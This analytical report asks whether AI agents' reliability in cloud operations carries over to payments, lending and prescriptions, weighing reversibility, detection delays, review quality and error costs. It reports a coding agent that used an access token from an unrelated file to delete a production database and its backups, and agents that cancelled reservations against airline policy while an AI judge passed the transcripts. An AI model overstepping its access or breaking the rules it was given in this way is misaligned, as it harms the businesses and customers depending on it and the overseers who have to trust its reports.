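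A mistaken trade usually can't be undone faithfully, because reversing it doesn't necessarily recover the money spent. Suppose an agent buys 1,000 shares at $50 by mistake and sells them an hour later at $48. The company again owns none of the shares, but it has lost $2,000 plus fees. If the price had risen enough to cover the fees, the company would have made money, so the outcome depends on how the price moves, not on how well the agent reverses the trade. An exchange might cancel an obviously mistaken trade, but that would be the exchange's decision.

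Chen and colleagues write that perfect undo in the cloud remains a practical challenge where an action affects an application's own data or the outside world, and that some operations need compensation instead. Their guarantee of faithful undo covers an agent restarting a service, but if the restarted service then emails 10,000 customers, undoing the restart cannot recall the emails.

### Sagas and compensating transactions

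Database researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. A conventional database transaction either completes in full or changes nothing, which works well for transactions that take milliseconds. Long ones can delay everyone else who needs the same data. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed sagas in 1987, as Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues recount in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026). A saga splits a long transaction into short ones that each complete separately, and pairs each with a compensating transaction. If a later step fails, the program runs the compensations for the earlier steps.

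Perera and colleagues use the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel and then can't get a car. To cancel the trip, it has to cancel the hotel and the flight. Since each booking took effect immediately, other people may have acted on it before the cancellation. The hotel may have turned away another guest, and cancelling the booking doesn't undo that.

The RAC system applies sagas to agents whose steps aren't planned in advance. It logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative. If that fails too, it compensates for everything done so far in reverse order. To do this, it needs to know which tool undoes which, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". Developers can declare these pairs; otherwise, RAC uses a language model to infer them.

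In one test, an agent has to book flights for three people, but the third booking always fails, so the agent has to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two runs out of three, and ordinary agents succeeded in none. When Perera and colleagues switched to GPT-5.4, a stronger model, RAC succeeded in none of three. Three runs are too few to rank the methods, but these are poor results for a task where the agent only has to cancel two bookings to undo its work.

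Agents can also compensate too much. SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans everything in advance, got stuck in a loop of replanning when the researchers removed its usual limits, and carried out 34,000 unnecessary compensations. In a simulation this costs only computing time, but real cancellations often carry a fee. (Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could run it, so its original authors might have got better results.)

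RAC's treatment of tools without a compensating action is more worrying for payments. If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. Raising an error instead would block harmless operations such as printing text, which have no compensating action either. But RAC would then treat an irrevocable money transfer the same way as a print command. The RAC paper acknowledges this problem and adds that no compensation system can help if an action has side effects and nothing compensates for them.

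Rolling back a step may be wrong even when it is possible. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that proposes meeting times, sends invitations, and is then found to have used an out-of-date calendar. The software can roll back the first step and run it again, but the invitations have already gone out and may name a time that the new run doesn't propose. DART checks whether later, completed work depends on the output of the failed step. If so, it blocks the partial rollback and reruns the whole task. In the paper's tests, it handled every case of this type correctly.

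A rerun still wouldn't remove the old invitations from anyone's inbox, and Yang and colleagues explicitly exclude unrestricted rollback of irreversible effects from their scope. A clinic has the same problem with a wrong prescription renewal. Staff can correct the patient's record in seconds, but the patient will still have the wrong tablets if the pharmacy has already filled the prescription.

### A database deleted with its backups

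Cloud operations has irreversible actions too. PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, kept its data with the hosting provider Railway. On 24 April 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Railway API*), a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that the agent hit a credentials problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the live production database, and deleting it took nine seconds. Railway stored the backups in the same volume, so they were lost too. The most recent other backup was three months old.

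The agent wasn't meant to be able to delete volumes. It found an access token in a file unrelated to its task, according to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletion.

More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It eventually did. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, reports that the customer is running again "with all their data". (Some accounts, including the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), list significant data loss, which was evidently temporary.)

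This was an exact restoration, but for more than a day nobody at PocketOS could have known it would be. Only Railway could carry out the recovery, not the agent or PocketOS. The rental companies got their bookings back, but they had spent that time serving customers without them.

Railway's web dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately and users could not undo them. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to API deletions, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports. A policy change was enough to make the same command much more reversible.

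In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 at another company destroyed a production database it had mistaken for a test one, and backups recovered only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

### Putting numbers on irreversibility

An insurer who wants to price an agent's mistakes needs something more precise than "hard to undo". Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a scale from 0 to 1 as part of a method they call trace-economic underwriting, which estimates insurable losses from logs of what agents do. Some of its values:

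| Action | Irreversibility |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching | 0.00 |
| Writing to a version-controlled file | 0.10 |
| Inserting into a database, with rollback | 0.20 |
| Deleting, with a way to restore | 0.70 |
| Sending an email or other external message | 0.80 |
| Committed financial transaction | 0.90 |
| Permanent deletion | 1.00 |

Xu and colleagues chose these values themselves rather than estimating them from observed recoveries. They intend the values as defaults, to be overridden in deployments where backups, transaction logs or approval procedures change what people can undo. Similarly, their loss figures come from scenarios based on public incidents, not from insurance claims.

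The choice of value has a large effect, because the method multiplies by it:

risk score = irreversibility × (weighted sum of the number of things affected, uncertainty, timing, and how clearly the agent caused the effect)

If the terms in brackets are equal, a committed financial transaction scores 4.5 times as high as a database insert with rollback (0.90 / 0.20). A team that assumes its rollback works without testing it could therefore face several times the risk it estimates.

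In the paper's example, an agent repairs some code and then runs a migration, a bulk change to stored data, on a production database without a trial run. The migration is assigned an irreversibility of 0.90, the same as a committed payment, and its risk score is 0.621. With a tested rollback, its irreversibility would fall to 0.20 and its risk score to about 0.14. Railway's change of policy would similarly lower the irreversibility of an API deletion from around 1.00 to around 0.70.

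A single number leaves out some of the information in the first table of this section. It groups a deletion reversible for ten minutes with one reversible for 90 days, because both are deletions "with a way to restore". It also leaves out who holds the means of recovery, which was the whole problem for PocketOS during those 30 hours. A company can use the scale to rank its own actions once it has put in its own values, but the scale can't show that finance is 4.5 times as irreversible as cloud operations.

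### Does reversibility belong to domains or to actions?

Reversibility depends on the particular action and its setting. A company can cancel a payment before settlement more easily than PocketOS could recover its database, and rebooking a clinic appointment is usually easier than either. It is therefore wrong to class cloud actions in general as reversible and financial ones as irreversible. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) makes a similar distinction within technical work. Coding agents have Git, a version-control system that lets them easily return to earlier code. Incident response, a large part of cloud operations, has no such system, and the paper lists it with supply chains among the fields where effects are often irreversible.

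Domains differ in their mix of easy-to-undo and hard-to-undo actions. Much of a cloud agent's work consists of restarts and rollbacks on machines the company controls. A payments agent's main job is to move money to people outside the company, which is hard to undo. An average recovery rate from cloud operations doesn't show this difference, just as an average error rate doesn't show the mix of easy and hard cases.

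For premise 3, the finance team should compare actions one at a time. The premise is false for released payments, executed trades and drugs that a patient has started taking. It might be true for appointments, and for scheduled payments if staff can cancel them until the evening. The team could let the agent schedule payments and have a person release them. These differences in reversibility are also a reason to report an agent's record separately for each class of action, as the Agent Reliability Profile of Hsu and colleagues does.

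### Could better undo tools close the gap?

Railway added a 48-hour undo within days, so the gap between domains may be mostly due to missing software. Mraz and colleagues note that when an agent triggers a payment by mistake, the software coordinating the agent can currently do little more than take a compensating action. They propose that outside services should either offer a compensating action for every change or make changes tentative by default, using a pattern called try-confirm-cancel. For a payment, "try" would reserve the money, "confirm" would send it and "cancel" would release the reservation. Each service would also declare which of its operations are reversible and how to reverse them.

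Holding an agent's actions for a while so that people can cancel them is a good idea, and I expect it to work for many bookings, deletions and payments. A company can already build a simple version by holding its agent's payments overnight in its own queue. If someone catches a wrong payment in the queue, the company can cancel it instead of having to seek a refund from a stranger a day later.

A hold on a payment only delays the point at which it becomes final, so a wrong payment still goes out a day later if nobody checks the queue. If a person confirms every payment, the agent's record is no longer an autonomy result. A hold supports autonomy only if software or occasional human checks catch the wrong payments and let the rest through.

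Waiting can also cause problems. A trader who holds an order overnight gets a different price, and a patient who needs an antibiotic tonight can't wait for a 48-hour window to close. Giving a payer longer to undo a payment also makes the recipient wait longer before relying on it, and a supplier may refuse to ship goods while the buyer can still withdraw the payment. Mraz and colleagues leave open how long tentative changes should last.

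Undo tools work only on what software controls. They can restore a database or cancel a reservation, but they can't remove a drug from someone's body or make someone forget a confidential diagnosis sent to them by mistake. A wrong prescription can be fully undone only before the patient takes the first dose, which may be the same evening, possibly before the clinic has any sign that something is wrong.

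## Evidence availability: who can tell that an action was wrong, and when

According to premise 4, people will notice an agent's errors as quickly in the target domain as in the source domain. In the invented cloud record, engineers noticed all ten errors within minutes, because a bad deployment quickly makes pages slow or unavailable and monitoring software raises an alert. Nothing similar happens when an agent pays a forged invoice or renews a drug the patient should have stopped taking.

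### Before, during and after the decision

Evidence availability is how much the agent, its reviewer and its evaluator can learn about whether an action is right, and how soon. Before acting, the agent has only the information its tools return. A reviewer, where there is one, can check the proposed action when deciding whether to approve it. An evaluator judges the agent's record later and can also look at what happened after the action.

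The table compares four kinds of evidence, each with an action that depends on it. The delays are rough estimates and vary a lot between cases.

| Action and evidence | What the agent has before acting | What a reviewer can check | What an evaluator can learn later | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling back a deployment (service telemetry) | Live measurements, logs, recent changes | The same data, plus a trial on a small share of traffic | Whether the service recovered | Minutes, or much longer for corrupted data |
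| Paying a supplier (reconciliation) | The invoice, the order, the supplier's record | The same documents, plus a call to the supplier | Whether the bank statement matches the books, and whether anyone complains | Days to weeks |
| Deciding on a loan (default) | The application and credit history | The same documents, perhaps an employer's confirmation | Whether the borrower repaid, if the lender made the loan | Months to years |
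| Renewing a prescription (patient outcome) | The patient's record | The record, and the patient if there is time to ask | How the patient did on the drug | Hours to years |

Telemetry is the measurements and logs that programs send out automatically. An engineer can compare the telemetry from before a rollback with the telemetry from after it.

Payment reconciliation matches a company's books against its bank statement. It is a good test of whether payments were recorded accurately, but it reveals little about whether they should have been made. If an agent pays a forged invoice and records the payment correctly, the books and the statement agree. The company may learn of the mistake only when the real supplier asks for its money a month later.

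Evidence that a loan approval was wrong can take months or years to appear. Many lenders count a borrower as in default once a payment is 90 days late, so if the first instalment is due a month after approval, the earliest possible default comes about four months after approval. Some borrowers pay for two years and then stop. A default also doesn't prove that the approval was wrong, because lenders expect some sound loans to fail.

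Patient outcomes have the same ambiguity. An allergic reaction can appear within an hour, but doctors prescribe blood-pressure drugs partly to prevent strokes years later. If a patient on one of these drugs has a stroke anyway, renewing the prescription may still have been right.

### How errors build up during the delay

Outcome delay is the time between an action and the first reliable sign of whether it was right. The number of wrong actions that an agent takes during that time is, on average:

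wrong actions = actions per day × error rate × delay in days

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, or two a day. The last column of the table gives the error rate the agent would need to do as well as it does with a ten-minute delay.

| Outcome delay | Wrong actions before the first sign | Error rate needed to match the ten-minute case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.014 | 1 in 100 |
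| 2 days | 4 | 1 in 28,800 |
| 90 days | 180 | About 1 in 1.3 million |

So an agent with the same error rate in both domains can leave 180 wrong actions undiscovered in finance and almost none in the other. A more accurate agent could hardly make up for that. The finance team would do better to shorten the delay in discovering errors or let the agent take fewer actions.

The formula assumes that the agent works evenly around the clock and that every error surfaces after the same delay. In practice, a few errors surface much later than the rest, and those matter most. If 90% of errors are discovered in ten minutes and the other 10% take 90 days, about 18 wrong actions are undiscovered at any time, nearly all of them from the slower 10%. A cloud team could accurately report a median delay of ten minutes and still have this problem. Corrupted data is a likely cause, because a program can write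 wrong values for weeks while every page loads normally.

A long delay can also make a trial useless. Suppose a company tries out the agent for 30 days with an outcome delay of 90 days. The agent takes 6,000 actions and gets 60 of them wrong, but by day 30 nobody has seen an error. If the outcomes were known, zero errors in 6,000 independent actions would suggest a true error rate below about 0.05%. Here, the company would see zero errors on day 30 whatever the true rate was. It has to wait until day 120 for all 60 errors to surface.

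The first sign also has to be reliable, and even in the cloud it isn't always. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in cloud operations, gives the example of a faulty release of a payment service that keeps filling up memory. Payment calls slow down, the checkout program retries them, and the extra traffic makes everything slower. Restarting part of the service may bring the response time down for a while without fixing the fault. An evaluator who checked after ten minutes would record a success. Rolling back the release removes the cause, but the survey treats recovery as complete only when the service meets its targets again and the queues have cleared.

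### Outcomes that nobody observes

Waiting doesn't always reveal whether a decision was wrong. A lender that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it (Chen, Li and Mao, *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, 2023). Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome, or "label". According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017. Their main example was bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have turned up in court.

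Suppose an agent decides on 1,000 loan applications, approving 600 and refusing 400, and 18 of the approved borrowers default. If we simplify by counting each default as a wrong decision, the recorded error rate is 18 / 600 = 3%. But refusing someone who would have repaid is also an error, and the lender has no record of those errors. The error rate across all 1,000 decisions could therefore be anywhere from 1.8% (18 errors), if none of the 400 would have repaid, to 41.8% (418 errors), if all of them would have. More years of repayment data on the approved loans won't narrow this range.

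The agent could improve its recorded error rate by refusing more people. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that the available data measure something different from what the decision-maker needs to know. A lender wants to know how likely an applicant is to repay, but its data show only how likely applicants are to repay if someone has already judged them a good risk.

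Clinicians can observe a patient's outcome only under the treatment that the patient received. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls this problem "intervention effects" and distinguishes it from selective labels. If a patient recovers after taking an antibiotic, the clinic can't tell from that patient whether the infection would have cleared up anyway. The problem is worse when a decision helps to bring about the predicted outcome. Doctors sometimes have to predict whether a comatose patient will recover before deciding whether to continue life support. If they withdraw it from someone who would have recovered, the patient's death makes their mistaken prediction look correct.

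The same problem occurs in diagnosis, where medical statisticians call it verification bias. Suppose an agent decides which patients with chest pain need further tests. The clinic gets a definite diagnosis only for the patients the agent sends for tests. If the clinic measures the agent's accuracy only on those patients, it leaves out the patients sent home, whose heart attacks the agent may have missed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* cites Corbin and colleagues (2023), who found that evaluating a model only on patients with known outcomes can substantially bias the estimate of its performance.

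A cloud engineer can't see what would have happened without a given rollback, but can often run the old and new versions side by side on different shares of the traffic, or put the suspect version back for a minute and watch. A doctor can't give the same patient both treatments for the same infection. Medical researchers instead randomise treatments between patients, which shows the average effect for the group but not whether a particular decision was right.

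A lender could do something similar by approving a random sample of the applicants its agent would refuse. This would provide the missing labels but cause some extra defaults. Chen, Li and Mao's method avoids those defaults by using differences between human decision-makers. If one loan officer is more lenient than another and applicants reach them more or less at random, the lenient officer's loans show how some of the strict officer's refusals would have turned out. The method works less well once a single agent makes every decision by the same rule, because those differences disappear.

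The 3% in the loan example covered only the approved loans. If an evaluator instead divides the recorded errors by all of the agent's actions, the resulting rate is too low whenever some errors went unrecorded:

recorded error rate = true error rate × share of errors that someone records

Suppose a cloud agent gets 1% of its actions wrong and engineers record 95% of those errors, giving a recorded error rate of 0.95%. An agent in a clinic gets 2% wrong, but staff record only 35% of the errors, so its recorded rate is 0.7%. The clinic's agent has the lower recorded rate even though its true error rate is twice as high. Anyone comparing two domains by their recorded rates therefore needs an estimate of the share of errors that people record in each.

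### What cloud engineers don't see

The cloud record is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues describe three kinds of gap in operational evidence. Some evidence is missing because nobody instrumented a program or because the program keeps only a sample of its logs. Some is wrong, for example because two machines' clocks are out of sync, and some arrives after the decision. A better model doesn't fix this, because reasoning can't supply a missing measurement.

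Agents also make poor use of the evidence they do have. A large online service consists of many small programs that call one another, so a fault in one can show up as an error elsewhere. Finding the origin is called root cause analysis. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRCA 2.0*, built a test of 500 such failures. They caused the faults deliberately, so they knew where each one began and could trace its effects forward to the symptom. Their test therefore records the fault's whole path, whereas older datasets label only its origin. They then tested 11 leading language models.

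| What counts as success | Average share of cases |
|---|---|
| The agent names at least one faulty service correctly | 76.0% |
| It also connects that service to the symptom by a verified causal path | 61.5% |
| It names the exact set of root causes | 20.7% |

About a fifth of the correct answers in the top row therefore had no verified path behind them (14.5 of 76.0 points). The agent may have guessed well or recognised a familiar pattern. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) calls this "keyword luck" and recommends labels that record the evidence for each step. The 20.7% measures how often the agent found every cause without wrongly naming any other service. An agent that finds one of two causes may repair that one, see the response time improve and close the incident. All three figures are averages over 11 models, so the best model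 may have done considerably better.

A related study, *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that better models don't automatically give better explanations. It analysed 5,000 diagnoses by AI agents. Replacing Qwen3.5-Plus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same agent software raised the share of correctly located faults from 79.2% to 90.0%. Among correct diagnoses, however, the score for how well the agent reconstructed the links along which the fault had spread hardly changed (0.66 and 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1). The two studies share several authors and a similar approach, so they don't independently confirm each other.

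Lu and colleagues also read 154 failed diagnoses. In 30.0% of the failures with Sonnet and 44.2% of those with Qwen, the agent had taken silence or missing data as a sign that a service was healthy. However, a service that has crashed completely may send no error messages. A manager makes the same mistake by treating a clinic's empty incident log as proof of safe prescribing.

Older test results probably make cloud faults look easier to see than they are. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) examined popular public datasets and found that in most cases the faulty service was also the one with the most prominent symptoms, so an agent could find it by looking at symptom prominence alone. Zhao and colleagues note that records from real operations over-represent incidents that somebody detected and wrote up.

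The cloud keeps its advantage on premise 4, but only for evidence about outcomes, which is good and fast. Evidence about causes is much weaker. An engineer can see that customers are able to log in again without knowing why they couldn't before. A cloud record of quick recoveries therefore doesn't show that the agent understood the faults it fixed. This matters for transfer to domains where nobody can quickly see the outcome, because people there have to rely more on the agent's explanation, which was lacking in these tests.

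### What a reviewer can check in the time available

A company that is unsure of its agent will often have a person approve the important actions. It may later cite a low rejection rate as evidence that the reviewer is no longer needed. The strength of that evidence depends on what the reviewer could check. Anthropic estimates that 73% of tool calls had a human in the loop, but the estimate doesn't show what those people could verify.

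An on-call engineer is in a fairly good position to judge an agent's proposed action. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which a service becomes too slow after a routine deployment. The agent looks up recent changes and who owns them, runs a few queries on logs and measurements, and proposes to switch off the new feature or redirect traffic. The engineer can check within minutes whether the slowdown began just after the deployment. Before the fix reaches everyone, it passes automatic policy checks and goes to a small share of the traffic, with triggers that reverse it if things get worse. The engineer doesn't have to be certain before approving the fix, because this trial will expose many of the wrong approvals.

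A payments reviewer has no such trial to rely on. If one person has to approve all of the invented agent's 200 actions in an eight-hour day, they have 2.4 minutes for each. That is enough time to compare an invoice with an order and a delivery note, but not to call the supplier on a number already on file and ask whether its bank account has changed, which is the check that would catch a common kind of fraud. The approval then mostly confirms that the documents match, which the agent could have established itself.

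A clinician reviewing a prescription renewal can check the dose, the recorded allergies and the latest blood tests. The record may not show whether the patient takes the tablets or what another clinic has since prescribed. The clinician could ask the patient, but may not do so when working through a queue of renewals between appointments. No one can verify at the time of approval whether the drug will help this patient.

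Reviewers also get used to agreeing. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without checking it properly, or despite evidence against it. Zhao and colleagues list it among the risks of operational agents and suggest watching for very short review times and for reviewers who don't open the evidence. They also note that an expert may accept a recommendation because the records it cites look familiar, even if contrary records were left out.

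Automation bias can make an agent seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose 1% of 200 daily payments are wrong and a careful reviewer catches 80% of them. The reviewer rejects 0.8% of payments, and 0.4 wrong payments a day get through. A year later, the reviewer has come to trust the agent and catches only 20%. The rejection rate has fallen to 0.2%, which looks like a fourfold improvement, but the agent makes as many errors as before and four times as many reach the bank. A company that plans to give its agent more authority because the rejection rate is falling should first measure how many errors its reviewers catch, for instance by adding deliberately wrong payments to the queue and stopping them before release.

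In hospitals, prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and unusual doses, and doctors override many of the warnings. Often they are right to, because the patient has taken the combination for years or the risk is trivial. But a doctor who dismisses dozens of warnings in a shift may also dismiss one that matters. A log of overrides doesn't show which ones were right, so counting them all as software mistakes would underrate the software and hide the doctors' errors. Warnings that doctors obey are no easier to judge, because the patient doesn't take the drug and nobody learns whether it would have done harm.

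Replacing the human reviewer with a second AI model saves time but doesn't supply missing information. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports on 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. In one, a customer asks to cancel a reservation, and the agent cancels it although the airline's policy forbids it. The conversation ends politely, and the AI judge that reads the transcript passes it. Human annotators confirmed 11 cases in which an agent had changed the database against the rules. The judge passed 10 or all 11, depending on the set-up, and a judge built on a stronger model passed 6. When the stronger judge was also given the policy document, it caught all 11 but wrongly failed most of the conversations in which the agent had acted correctly.

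The original judge gave the same verdict on 98.2% of conversations when it judged them twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2%. A simple rule caught all 11 forbidden changes by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had occurred. Eleven cases are few, and the rule relied on the benchmark to know whether a change was called for, which a real company couldn't do. Still, the comparison suggests that a reviewer should look at what the agent did to the database as well as what it wrote to the customer.

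Im also tested safeguards that checked each action before it took effect, but they didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the conversations that Im traced, the safeguards rejected valid requests because the summary they received left out the status of the order and whether the customer had proved their identity. A human reviewer who works from a short summary on an approval screen could easily have the same problem.

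### Records, audits and random samples

Banks and hospitals keep far better records than most cloud teams. Every payment appears on a statement, every prescription has a date and a name on it, and auditors and regulators can inspect these records for years. The records are very useful for tracing what an agent did, but Premise 4 also requires someone to recognise from them, in reasonable time, that an action was wrong.

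The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined the care of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018 and identified those who had been harmed. It later asked the hospitals whether their own reporting and surveillance systems had picked up these events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that about half had been missed. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), hospitals gave answers on 266 events, of which 49% were missing from their systems and another 16% were unclear, leaving about 35% definitely captured. The events were counted whether or not an error was involved, so this figure isn't a direct estimate of how many of an agent's mistakes a hospital would record, but it does make the invented clinic's share of 35% look plausible.

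Outside authorities did not always learn of the patient harm events that hospitals captured. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, hospitals were required to report 15 of 94 captured events to state or federal authorities, and had reported 5 of those. Hospitals also investigated few of the events they captured.

Hospitals can reduce part of this with more effort and better definitions, because staff often didn't regard an event as harm or had no procedure for reporting it. The share of uncaptured events has already fallen from 86% in 2012, a figure noted by TechTarget. Other reasons are harder to deal with. OR Manager (2025) reports that 20% said they couldn't tell the harm apart from the patient's underlying illness, and 4% said it appeared only after the patient had gone home. More detailed records of the hospital stay would do little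 about either problem.

The inspectors found the events, which is a point in favour of audits. But the patients left hospital in 2018, and the report on how many had suffered harm came out in 2022. An agent that took two wrong actions a day would make over 2,000 mistakes in three years. An audit on that timescale can't stop the agent early, though it can still correct the record.

Audits work much better when they are quick and the sample is random. An auditor who examines only suspicious payments learns nothing about the ones that looked fine, so the selective labels problem returns. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists financial auditing among the fields where researchers have encountered this problem. Suppose instead that the finance team picks 300 of the agent's payments at random and checks each one thoroughly, including a call to the supplier. If 1% of all payments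 were wrong, the chance of finding no wrong payments in the sample would be about 5% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). At 15 minutes each, the checks take 75 hours for a sample equal in size to a day and a half of payments. Many companies can afford this, and it gives them an answer in days instead of the weeks they would wait for complaints.

For payments, the objection is largely right if the company carries out such checks. The finance team would then be relying on its own audit rather than on how quickly cloud engineers notice a crash. For prescription renewals, an auditor can establish whether the agent followed the guidelines and whether it overlooked anything in the record, but often not whether the patient was better off. For refused loans, an auditor has the same application the agent had and no repayment history to compare it with.

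## Error costs: why the same error rate can be acceptable in one domain and not in another

Premise 5 is that an error does about as much harm in the target domain as in the source domain. Few people would accept this for prescriptions, since a wrong drug is worse than a slow web page. It is hard to say how much worse, but the difference determines how low an agent's error rate must be before a company can stop reviewing its actions.

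### The cost of an error after recovery

Error cost is the loss from a wrong action after any recovery. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt a formula that banks use for bad loans:

loss after recovery = magnitude × (1 − ψ)

Here ψ is the chance that someone detects the error in time, multiplied by the chance that they can then correct it. If an agent sends $4,000 to the wrong account, and the company has a 50% chance of noticing in time and a 60% chance of then getting the money back, ψ is 0.3 and the expected loss is $2,800.

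Putting separate averages into this formula can understate the loss, because the largest errors are often the hardest to recover from. Suppose half of an agent's wrong payments are $1,000 duplicates, of which the company recovers 90%, and the other half are $4,000 payments to fraudsters, of which it recovers nothing. Multiplying the average wrong payment ($2,500) by the average share lost (55%) gives a loss of $1,375. The actual average loss is $2,050, because the company loses $100 on each duplicate and $4,000 on each payment to a fraudster. Staff time and late fees add another $950, so a wrong payment costs $3,000 on average.

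Nagaraj and Lee found the same effect in a simulation of customer-service agents under occasional attack. An attack made harmful actions more likely, recovery less likely and the reach of each action wider at the same time. Multiplying the separate averages gave an expected financial loss of $838 per session, but the true average was $1,775. They invented the parameters, so only the direction of the gap is informative.

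### When a review pays for itself

Suppose an agent gets a share p of its actions wrong, and each uncaught error costs L on average. The company can have a person review each action before it takes effect. Each review costs c, and reviews catch a share d of the errors.

- Without review, the expected cost per action is p × L.
- With review, it is c + (1 − d) × p × L.

Review is cheaper when c is less than d × p × L. The break-even error rate is therefore:

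p\* = c / (d × L)

Review saves more than it costs only above p\*. The table uses invented figures, with c = $15 and d = 0.9 throughout. The last two columns are for 1,000 actions by an agent with the running example's 1% error rate.

| | Loss per error | Break-even error rate | Cost of reviewing 1,000 actions | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud rollback | $200 | 8.3% | $15,000 | $1,800 |
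| Supplier payment | $3,000 | 0.56% | $15,000 | $27,000 |
| Prescription renewal | $5,000 | 0.33% | $15,000 | $45,000 |

A 1% error rate is well below the break-even rate for cloud operations but above the break-even rates for finance and healthcare. The cloud team is therefore right to let the agent work alone. The finance team would lose $12,000 per 1,000 payments by doing the same, even if premise 2 is true and the agent errs no more often on payments than on rollbacks.

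The finance team could save more by reviewing only the riskier payments. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 payments go to suppliers with new bank details, and that the agent gets 8 of these wrong and 2 of the other 900. The error rate is 8% for the first group, above the break-even rate of 0.56%, and 0.22% for the second, below it. Reviewing only the 100 costs $1,500 and avoids $21,600 of losses, a net saving of $20,100, compared with $12,000 for reviewing all 1,000. The agent can then make 90% of the payments without review. More generally, Xu and colleagues recommend intervening when the expected loss avoided is at least the added cost of the control, rather than whenever an agent uses a tool that sounds dangerous.

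An error rate below break-even doesn't make an agent safe. If a tired payments reviewer catches only 20% of errors, the break-even rate rises to 15 / (0.2 × 3,000) = 2.5%, and an agent with a 1% error rate seems to qualify for autonomy even though it hasn't improved. The review is no longer worth $15, but without it the company still loses an average of $30 per payment to errors. The company should improve the review or compare the agent with the staff who used to make the payments.

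### Whose losses count

The result also depends on whose losses go into L. Suppose that of the $5,000 for a wrong renewal, $500 falls on the clinic in extra appointments and complaints and $4,500 falls on the patient. A clinic that counts only its own costs gets a break-even rate of 15 / (0.9 × 500) = 3.3%. It would save money by letting an agent with a 1% error rate work unreviewed, while its patients would lose three times as much as the reviews had cost. (Per 1,000 renewals, the clinic saves $15,000 on reviews, and the patients bear another $40,500 in losses.)

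If an outage hurts a cloud company's own sales, the losses it counts when making decisions may be fairly close to the total losses, including those of its customers. A decision rule that worked there could still fail in a clinic, where that gap may be larger.

Contracts can also shift losses. Xu and colleagues note that AI providers often disclaim consequential damages, which leaves users with uncompensated losses. They also simulated an insurer that charges every customer the same price for the same model. Customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, and some financial deployments received an implicit subsidy of up to $55,000. These figures come from a synthetic portfolio, but the cause of the subsidy is real: the same command from the same model can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a financial workflow.

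### Putting a price on an injury

The $5,000 for a wrong renewal is an average. It could mean that 199 out of 200 wrong renewals do no harm and the other one causes an injury priced at $1 million. Many people would object to putting a price on an injury, because any price implies that a large enough saving on staff time would justify the injury. Whoever picks the price also has a lot of influence over the result.

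Nagaraj and Lee make a similar objection about harms in general. They see no defensible exchange rate between dollars, exposed customer records and rule breaches, and write that fixing one "hides a value judgement inside a constant". They would set a separate limit for each kind of harm, plus a limit on irreversible catastrophes that no saving elsewhere can relax.

Medical researchers use decision-curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, to test without using prices whether a diagnostic test or prediction model leads to better decisions. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain it with prostate biopsies. A doctor might be willing to do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer, and so would do a biopsy when the risk is above 10%. A 10% risk is odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor considers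 a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. At a threshold of 20%, the ratio would be four, as *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains.

The ratio works as an exchange rate between true and false alarms:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

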